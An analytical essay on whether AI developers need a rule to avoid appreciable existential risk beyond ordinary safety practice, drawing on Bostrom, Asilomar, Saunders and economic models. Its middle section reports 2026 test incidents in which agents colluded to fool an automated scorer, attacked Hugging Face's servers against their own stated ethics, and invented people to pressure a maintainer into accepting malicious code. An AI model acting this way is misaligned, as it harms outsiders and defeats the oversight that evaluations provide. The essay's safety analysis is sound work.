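# Avoiding actions that carry appreciable existential risk: does AI development need this rule as well as careful research?

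## What does the rule say, and what is research-level caution?

The avoidance rule is a proposed norm that people who build advanced artificial intelligence should, whenever possible, avoid actions that carry appreciable existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as irreversible loss of control to AI systems. Some people think developers need this rule as well as careful research practice, while others reply that good safety practice already covers it. People interpret the rule in several ways, and the reply is more plausible on some interpretations than on others.

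### Existential and catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly each person is affected) and probability. He called a harm endurable if people can recover from it or cope with it, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

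Two of Bostrom's examples show why the line between endurable and existential risks matters. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable, which he notes does not mean acceptable, because humanity could eventually recover. Survivors would rebuild, and they could draw lessons for the next crisis. In the other example, engineers give a mathematical problem to a superintelligent machine (one with far greater intellectual powers than any human), and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and chemical plants largely by trial and error, but Bostrom argues that this method is useless against a disaster that leaves no one to learn from it.

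Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. Laws tend to define it by deaths or money. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The definition has no separate category for human extinction, which would exceed the casualty threshold by a factor of about 160 million.

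A federal statute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, defines the two separately. Existential risk is the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilization (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The statute's definition of existential risk is narrower than Bostrom's in one respect that matters for AI. Bostrom would include a future in which AI systems took permanent control but left people alive, because his "crunch" category covers futures in which human life continues with its potential permanently thwarted. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that usage remains unsettled. The wider sense is more useful for AI, since much of what people fear is permanent loss of control.

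### Where the wording comes from

The rule's wording goes back at least to March 2017, when it appeared in a criticism of the Asilomar AI Principles. At the start of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered researchers and industry figures at Asilomar in California to see whether they shared a vision for AI. The organizers surveyed the participants, small groups rewrote the drafts, and a last survey measured support for every version of each principle. At least 90% of participants backed each of the 23 principles on the final list, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Principle 21 of the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) requires that risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", be met with "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".

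Ariel Conn then asked six researchers and philosophers about principle 21 for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), an article on the institute's website. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, replied "How could I disagree?", since nobody proposes to ignore a technology's risks. Nate Soares considered it a defect that the principle was so easy to accept. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems reliable. He found the principle too vague and said it left out two claims: that "we should avoid taking actions with appreciable existential risks whenever possible", and that many methods of designing AI with superhuman powers of learning, reasoning and planning, including the default methods, carry such risks.

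The first claim is a norm that mentions no technology, and the second is a factual claim about the world. A developer can consistently accept the norm, deny the factual claim and keep building. Only someone who accepts both is committed to giving up the default methods. Weld's one reservation about the Asilomar principle was about the facts. He was uneasy with what he took to be its implicit premise, that AI systems have a significant probability of posing an existential risk. Much of the argument that seems to be about the rule is probably about this premise.

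Soares did not oppose the Asilomar project, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) records that MIRI staff were among the signatories. Oddly, his redraft of principle 21 leaves out the avoidance rule. In it he warns of enormous accident risks and calls for "extraordinary care" and enough trust between research groups that nobody feels pressure to rush or cut corners. These points all concern how the work is done. Soares later went much further, arguing on the Future of Life Institute Podcast for an international ban on research toward superintelligence.

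Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about modern technology's power over nature and future generations, proposed an earlier, stricter version of the rule that was not about AI. He held that the existence of humanity as a whole must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action", a line that the Claremont Review of Books quotes in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. His version omits the qualifiers "appreciable" and "whenever possible". Chernilo explains in *Responsibility* (2017) that Jonas derived the duty to keep humanity going from the bare fact that humanity exists, where most moral philosophers would have looked for a principle of reason. The rule thus has several versions but no canonical text, and Soares's sentence is the earliest known use of the wording discussed here.

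### The four terms

"Avoid" could mean never taking the action, delaying it until the risk has fallen, or reaching the same goal another way. Soares's remark about default methods suggests the third meaning, because it allows for less dangerous methods.

The word "actions" could mean a single training run, the release of a model, or a whole ten-year research programme. The choice matters because small risks add up. Ten decisions that each carry a 1% chance of disaster together carry a chance of almost 10%. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), expects companies to face a series of such decisions, "each time rolling the dice" on whether the newest system has become dangerous. It is also unclear whether holding back counts as an action, for instance when a developer declines to build a system that would have defended against someone else's.

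"Appreciable" doesn't specify how probable the disaster has to be, or whose estimate counts. Bostrom thought that some subjective probability was enough to make a risk existential, even if physics later showed that nothing could have gone wrong. Many novel experiments meet that standard, and the word "appreciable" is meant to exclude most of them. How many it excludes depends on the probability threshold, and proposed thresholds differ widely. It also depends on whether the probability is estimated before or after precautions; the risk that remains after all planned precautions is called residual risk. *Big bang, low bar (2023)* uses its title as a slogan for the idea that the bar should fall as the possible damage grows. But that is a bar for taking a risk seriously, and people who do so may still decide to run the risk.

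"Whenever possible" doesn't specify what would make avoidance impossible. Taken literally, the phrase allows almost no exceptions, since a company can nearly always decline to train a model. But people who use such phrases tend to mean something looser, such as "without too much sacrifice" or "without letting a less careful rival take the lead". If the reading is loose enough, the exception covers nearly every case the rule was meant to prohibit.

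### Research-level caution

Research-level caution is the ordinary safety practice of a careful research team. For a team that builds large AI models, it comes to roughly this:

- testing a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior, with the thresholds for concern written down in advance;
- containing the model while its abilities are uncertain, by limiting who can use it and what it can reach;
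- releasing it in stages, to a few users before many;
- monitoring it in use;
- responding to incidents, which includes being able to withdraw a model and find out what went wrong.

Parts of this are already law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists some of the contents, including how the developer incorporates national and international standards and how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

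Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof is at the top, though he thinks it is out of reach for AI, and "vibes" are at the bottom. A safety case, an argument that dangerous behavior cannot happen, ranks near the top if the scientific community broadly accepts it and tests support it. Below it are extensive but unsuccessful attempts to bring out dangerous abilities in tests. Well below that is patching dangerous behavior without understanding its cause. He considers this unacceptable where catastrophe is possible, because nobody can tell how many similar faults remain.

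All these practices govern how people do a piece of work once someone has decided to do it. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune explains that he has chosen to do this work, and to do it carefully, because he thinks humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI and the benefits will probably outweigh the harms. He could follow every practice listed above without reconsidering that choice. Asilomar principle 22 also governs how the work is done. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for recursively self-improving AI systems, which do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and so it assumes that somebody will build them. Elsewhere, the Asilomar text urges people to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, corner-cutting on safety, and strong assumptions about the limits of AI, but it never tells them to avoid a line of research.

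Saunders saw this gap at OpenAI, where he worked for three years. While he was there, the company drew up its Preparedness Framework, which sorted models by how dangerous they were in areas such as cyberattack, biological weapons and autonomy. The top level, "Critical", covered models that could endanger humanity as a whole. By his account, the first draft included nothing about whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be Critical, and a senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI added one. The first draft was a fairly advanced form of research-level caution, while the added commitment is much closer to an avoidance rule.

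The same distinction appears in debates over the precautionary principle, a family of norms for action under uncertainty. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* separates three meanings of the term: a rule for choosing what to do, a rule for what to believe, and a requirement on how decisions are made. The avoidance rule is a rule of choice, research-level caution is mostly procedure, and the "low bar" slogan concerns belief. Someone can accept one of these without accepting the others. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, notes that a norm this weak would not necessarily rule out a risky experiment.

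### Later versions

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is the best-known text on extinction risk from AI and one of the least demanding. Its single sentence says that reducing this risk should be "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts were worried. It doesn't prohibit anything, so the chief executive of an AI company could sign it and continue building AI. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

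*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)* is much closer to Soares. It says the benefits of AI could justify the risks only if the risks were negligible, which it defines as under 0.001% per century, and it recommends developing AI slowly until then. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* applies the test to whole strategies rather than single acts. It aims to avoid any strategy that imposes "substantial risk of catastrophic harm", whether through loss of control, misuse or war between great powers. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute proposes a rule that can be applied without estimating a probability. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

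Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects, is easy to confuse with these. It tells anyone pursuing the impartial good to maximize the probability that the world escapes existential catastrophe. Suppose a developer could remove a 5% risk of extinction by running a separate 2% risk. Maxipok favors going ahead, while the avoidance rule, on its face, counts the developer's own 2% against doing so.

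Saunders's principles are the most detailed of the group. He starts by defining a high risk decision as one where there are reasonable arguments that some option risks disaster or worse, including human extinction. His second principle rules out actions that "impose significant risks to others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". To meet it, a developer must first assess the risk as thoroughly as possible. If the risk is more than negligible, the developer must write a case that includes harms to the rest of society, examines benefits as rigorously as harms, and shows that the benefits are far larger (he suggests perhaps tenfold). The case must also go to independent reviewers. Other principles call for developers to seek the broadest legitimate authority for the decision, write down in advance the conditions for leaving a race, and seriously try the alternatives to racing. His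 counterpart to "whenever possible" is to take steps toward a dangerous technology only "if there is truly no better way".

So Saunders lets benefits count, while Soares's sentence does not mention them. He presents this as second best. Ideally, he writes, a safety case would limit the risk to an acceptable level however useful the system was. He includes benefits because he fears that nobody will understand AI systems well enough to set such a limit.

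| Version | What triggers it | Can benefits outweigh the risk? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's 2017 sentence, in Conn | An action with appreciable existential risk | No provision for it; the only exception is "whenever possible" | An unspecified "we" |
| Asilomar principle 21, Future of Life Institute | Any risk from AI, with effort in proportion to expected impact | Left open; the duty is to plan and mitigate | Nobody by name; signing is voluntary |
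| 2023 extinction statement, Center for AI Safety | The risk of extinction from AI in general | Left open | Nobody in particular |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Existential risk above a negligible level | No | Those developing AI, by implication |
| Second principle, Saunders | Significant risk to others | Yes, on overwhelming evidence | Anyone who adopts it, with AGI companies chiefly in view |

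## Does the rule forbid anything that careful research would allow?

People who consider the avoidance rule redundant argue that careful researchers already take more precautions when the stakes are higher. A careful chemist takes few precautions with vinegar and many with nerve agents, and refuses to make some compounds at all, without needing a separate principle about nerve agents. Similarly, a research team that matches its precautions to the stakes will take extreme care when extinction is possible, and will stop when no available precaution is good enough. Asilomar principle 21 already covers this, since it requires effort in proportion to expected impact. On this view, telling the team that it must also avoid appreciable existential risk would not change what it does.

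To apply the avoidance rule, a developer has to find out whether an action carries appreciable existential risk, which means testing models, studying failures and estimating probabilities. Applying the rule therefore requires the caution of careful research, which developers seem able to practice without the rule. When two careful teams disagree about a project, they often disagree about how dangerous it is, and no rule can settle that disagreement.

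Developers sometimes hold back on ordinary safety grounds. After a serious security failure in July 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed the release of its Astra model while it re-examined its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that developers must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and also proposes slowing AI progress more generally. His "if at all" leaves room for stopping without the need for a second principle.

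All this is persuasive if "careful research" means whatever an ideally prudent team would do, but much less so if it means what careful teams actually do, such as testing, containment, staged release, monitoring and incident response.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to let one of its models run most of its AI research. The model would choose experiments, write the code, train new models and help design its own successor, while people review the results. Staff have tested the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior, restricted what it can access, run a small pilot, set up monitoring and rehearsed shutting everything down. With every standard precaution in place, they still estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of unrecoverable loss of control.

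The figure is invented, but the situation is fairly realistic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though none can yet design and develop its successor alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 risk report, gives scores from a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, scored 50.3%, and an internal model known only as Model 2 scored 62.8%.

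A developer who goes by the list of practices has done everything the list requires and can proceed while it keeps monitoring. The thresholds on such a list usually concern a model's capabilities, and crossing one triggers extra safeguards, which this developer has already installed.

A developer who follows the avoidance rule still has to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is appreciable and whether it can avoid the risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats only risks under 0.001% per century as negligible, and this one is at least 100 times that threshold. It also looks easy to avoid, since people can keep directing the research themselves and accept slower progress. Unless competition makes that impossible in some relevant sense, the rule forbids the handover.

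It is less clear whether caution proportionate to the stakes forbids the handover. One person who believes in such caution would stop because the loss would be total and permanent, while another would go ahead because the precautions are excellent, the remaining chance of that loss is small and the research might cure diseases. Both could sincerely call themselves careful. Their disagreement is a problem for the redundancy argument, which requires that proportionate caution obviously forbid the handover.

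### What remains after every precaution

The example depends on residual risk. Good practice reduces a risk and gives people some idea of how much remains, but nothing on the list specifies how much is too much.

Accepting some residual risk is rarely a scandal in other fields. Engineers who build bridges and aircraft do it, and when a bridge fails, other engineers study the wreck and build better ones. AI developers accept residual risk too, and sometimes put it in writing. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026 it had raised its broad rating for misalignment (roughly, behavior at odds with what a model's developers intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported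 that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz can think of several reasons to hold the model back, including that it may be dangerous or too specialized to be worth releasing. Nobody can tell from the word "low" alone whether it covers a risk of 1 in 1,000.

The risk estimate may also be wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR was criticizing the rigor of the argument, and the conclusion could still be true. But the chance that an analysis is wrong should be included in the estimate of risk. Suppose the staff in the example are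 95% sure that their analysis is sound, and that if it is unsound the real danger is 1 in 20. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.35% (roughly 1 in 290). Nearly three quarters of that comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

The rule doesn't remove this difficulty, since anyone applying it also needs an estimate. But a developer following only the list of practices can carefully estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000 and then go ahead, while under the rule that estimate is a reason to stop unless the developer can show that the risk is too small to matter or that it has no alternative.

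### When the test is the dangerous part

Testing is one of the main precautions, but in July 2026 two safety tests reached systems outside the organizations running them.

One happened at OpenAI while the company was running many agents (models that work through a task by themselves over many steps) on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board.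 Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked. Judging by their written reasoning, agents recognized that this was out of scope and unethical, and joined in anyway.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also got into other third-party accounts and parts of OpenAI's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported that they had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking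 whether the intrusion had affected customer data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Amodei, who runs an OpenAI competitor, says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

OpenAI had taken many precautions. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. A week later the company discovered a deeper compromise, took the affected service offline, repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the next day agents were exploiting a different weakness to get out. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staged release could not have protected anyone from the model behind most of the activity, because it was a research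 prototype that the company never intended to release.

The other test was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

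AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing the problem, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. No agent had escaped. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, both of which are common in such tests. It had considered this trade-off acceptable for earlier models, and says it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It also says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance.

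Neither incident was an existential event, because people could replace the stolen credentials, rebuild the servers and reject the code. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, which might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Humanity could recover even from that, so it would be catastrophic rather than existential in the sense used here. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how likely extinction is.

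Running a safety test can itself be hazardous. Testers remove safeguards and set hard tasks to see the most a model can do, which makes the test more dangerous than ordinary use in some respects. With current models, the damage is recoverable. If a future model could do unrecoverable damage, it might do so during its first serious test, so testing it first would no longer be the safe choice. The avoidance rule covers tests like any other action, and may forbid building a model that nobody can test safely.

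A defender of ordinary practice can fairly reply that it has already improved. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, a much stricter requirement than the one it worked under in July. But AISI tightened its requirement after an incident that everyone survived. One of the OpenAI investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one we get.

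### Small risks that add up

If the developer in the example takes the gamble *n* times, and each action independently has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, then all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 actions at 1 in 1,000 each, that is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

| Number of independent actions | Total risk at 1 in 1,000 each | Total risk at 1 in 100,000 each |
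|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

A hundred actions that each carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of existential catastrophe together carry a risk of about 9.5%, but a reviewer who looks at one action at a time will never see that total. A consistent reviewer who accepts the first action will accept all the others. The problem is worse when several companies are involved. If ten developers each take ten such actions, each will record a total risk of about 1%, and none of them will be responsible for the combined risk.

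The arithmetic depends on the strong assumption that the risks at each step are independent. If all the risk comes from one hidden flaw that is either present from the start or absent, a hundred repetitions may carry little more risk than one. But the risk could also grow from step to step, which seems quite possible when each model helps to build a more capable one. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles each time, the total risk reaches about 12% after seven steps.

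Rare events turn up when people run enough tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude models could have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorized access to outsiders' systems, or about one in every 47,000 transcripts. Someone who read 500 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 1% chance of finding any of these cases. Anthropic later found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had missed. All four were security breaches, and none came close to causing extinction. They were also not independent, since they all came from tests that the same outside partner had built and misconfigured.

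The avoidance rule handles accumulated risk better than ordinary practice only if "actions" means whole research programmes. A developer who applies it to each experiment separately, and decides each time that 1 in 1,000 is not appreciable, ends up with the same 9.5% total risk as developers without the rule. If the developer applies it to the whole programme, almost anyone would consider the total of nearly 10% appreciable. Ordinary practice could get the same result with a risk budget. For example, keeping the total for 100 actions to 0.1% would mean limiting the risk of each to about 1 in 100,000.

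### Choosing what to build

Lab safety procedures generally begin once someone has a project. Reviewers consider whether the team can run it safely and what safeguards it needs, but they rarely have reason to consider whether the team should have picked a different project.

Wijk and colleagues call the prototype that drove the attack in the OpenAI incident a "highly-persistent internal model", and OpenAI acknowledges that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Whether to make such a model, and how persistent to make it, are decisions about what to build. By the time staff were setting up ExploitGym, the model already existed, and they could only affect how well they contained it.

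In the worked example, too, the developer has options that would not appear on any checklist for the handover. It could give the model only safety research, or only narrow engineering tasks whose results people can check. It could also keep people in charge of choosing experiments. These alternatives matter under the avoidance rule because "whenever possible" requires the developer to look for another way to reach the goal.

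At least one developer, Anthropic, does review this choice and argues in writing for its whole line of work. Its February 2026 risk report covers its current strategy and the benefits of its operating as a frontier AI company. According to Mowshowitz, the August report also considers marginal risk, the difference that the company's own decisions make given what others will do. But Anthropic is arguing its own case, and Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its authority to request an external review of the August report.

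### If caution covers all of this

Most of the differences described so far would disappear if caution were defined to include a limit on residual risk, a running total of risk, a review of which projects to start and a willingness to stop. The main remaining difference is whether large enough benefits can justify an existential risk. Proportionate caution seems to allow this, but the rule, on its face, does not.

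But if caution includes all of these extra duties, the redundancy argument proves less than it appeared to. It was supposed to show that developers with good safety practices already do what the rule requires. Testing and monitoring are now only part of caution, so a developer can't point to them as evidence that it is cautious. The avoidance rule is also part of caution, and someone still has to write it down.

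The avoidance rule also differs from broad caution in form. Broad caution is like an instruction to drive at a sensible speed, while the rule is meant to work more like a speed limit. A speed limit is sometimes silly on an empty road, but people still want one because drivers in a hurry are bad at judging what speed is sensible.

In both July incidents, people relied on the sensible-speed kind of judgment. OpenAI's on-call staff considered an alert and let the test run, and AISI kept a trade-off that had been reasonable for weaker models. Both organizations already had strong reasons to be careful, but they seem to have lacked a condition, set in advance, that would have forced them to stop or reassess.

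These incidents are evidence for deciding things in advance, but much weaker evidence for the avoidance rule in particular. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI on June 27 thought the test might end humanity, so a rule about existential risk would not have changed the decision. A much more modest commitment, such as stopping any test in which agents communicate outside approved channels, would have done more good, and it belongs to ordinary safety practice.

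Mowshowitz makes the general case for fixed commitments. He expects that if a model technically crosses a company's risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He wants companies to honor thresholds even then, "because that is what commitments are for", and because people rushing toward a release will find reasons why this case doesn't count. He proposes a much higher bar for changing the rules, particularly in response to a pending event, but he doesn't want to make them impossible to relax, since nobody would then dare to make them strict. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about which models to release, so his worry about releases is mostly about the future.

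The worked example is the kind of case he has in mind. The staff have spent months on precautions, a competitor may be close behind, and 1 in 1,000 sounds small, so nearly everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the care already taken is proportionate. If the developer had publicly promised a year earlier not to hand over its research at any risk above 1 in 100,000, going ahead would openly break that promise. Staff could still shade the estimate downward, and the promise would not prevent that unless outsiders checked the figure. The wording of the avoidance rule alone protects less than such a promise, because a team that wants to proceed can decide that 1 in 1,000 is not "appreciable". The rule can add something under pressure only if someone defines that word beforehand.

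## Why not weigh the risk against the benefits?

A limit that a developer sets in advance will sometimes stop a project that looks well worth doing. In such cases, many economists and philosophers would drop the limit and weigh the risk against the benefits. They would usually do this by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and then choose the option with the highest total. On this approach, a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing control of AI would count heavily against a project, but a good enough chance of ending poverty or curing most diseases could outweigh it.

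Weighing the risk against the benefits is attractive because it includes people whom the avoidance rule seems to leave out, such as those who will die of diseases that a delayed technology could have cured. But problems arise when someone puts numbers on the risk and the benefits.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones did so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the probability that humanity still exists is e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. He sets the value of being dead at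 zero. Society then picks the *T* that maximizes

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

where *u* is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a given level of consumption. Population size drops out, because a larger population multiplies the gains and the losses equally.

Another year of AI is worth its risk if *δ* × *v* is no greater than *g*. Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6.

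Suppose *g* is 10%, five times the usual US growth rate, and *δ* is 1%. The expected loss from a year of AI is then 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6) and the gain is 10%, so society should start. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. Society should stop when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*, which is 10.

How soon that happens depends on *γ* (gamma), the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. At *γ* = 2, *v* reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%, so society runs the AI for 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4%. At *γ* = 3, society stops after 2.4 years, and the total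 risk is about 2%.

When *γ* = 1, the answer also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If the risk is 1%, society should run the AI for forty years, but if it is 2%, society should never switch it on, because the loss from a year of AI is then 12% and the gain only 10%. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", and nobody has a test that could tell one from the other.

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone at the start. He solves for the cut-off, the highest risk at which adopting AI is still better than never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves.

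| *γ* | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubles | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, lifespan doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The cut-off for infinite wealth is only 7.1% because wellbeing has a ceiling at *γ* = 2. An average American today is at 6 on Jones's scale and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption adds only one point, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that anyway. Longer lives have no such ceiling. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change how long people can expect to live, so doubling the lifespan raises the cut-off from about 5% to 29%.

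Published estimates of the risk fall between those two figures. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. At a risk of 10% and *γ* = 2, Jones's model favors developing AI if it makes people rich and doubles their lifespan, but not if it only makes them rich. The decision then depends on a medical forecast unrelated to the AI's safety.

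Jones does not offer his models as an answer to whether society should shut AI down. He acknowledges that they omit safety research, which might lower the risk and could make it best to wait. The models also treat the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people feel these are different, and that a model reflecting this could give stricter cut-offs. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk.

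### Counting future people

The obvious basis for the feeling that Jones mentions is that extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars in our local group of galaxy clusters could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, losing 1% of it is as bad as losing ten million years. So a utilitarian who wants as much total wellbeing as possible should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

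This expected-value reasoning is stricter about extinction than almost any rule, but a small change in its assumptions can reverse the result. When Jones gives more weight to the distant future, his cut-off for infinite consumption at *γ* = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, in line with Bostrom's argument. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91%, because the longer lives of future generations count for so much. The 91% figure depends on the choice being between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If people could wait and get the same longer lives from a safer system, Bostrom's argument for patience would apply again.

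The other assumption is about whose wellbeing counts. Even in 2003, Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people will die of old age if the technology comes too late. Bostrom (2026) develops this point in detail in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks AI development is better compared to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation than to Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

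His simplest model compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, doing so still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

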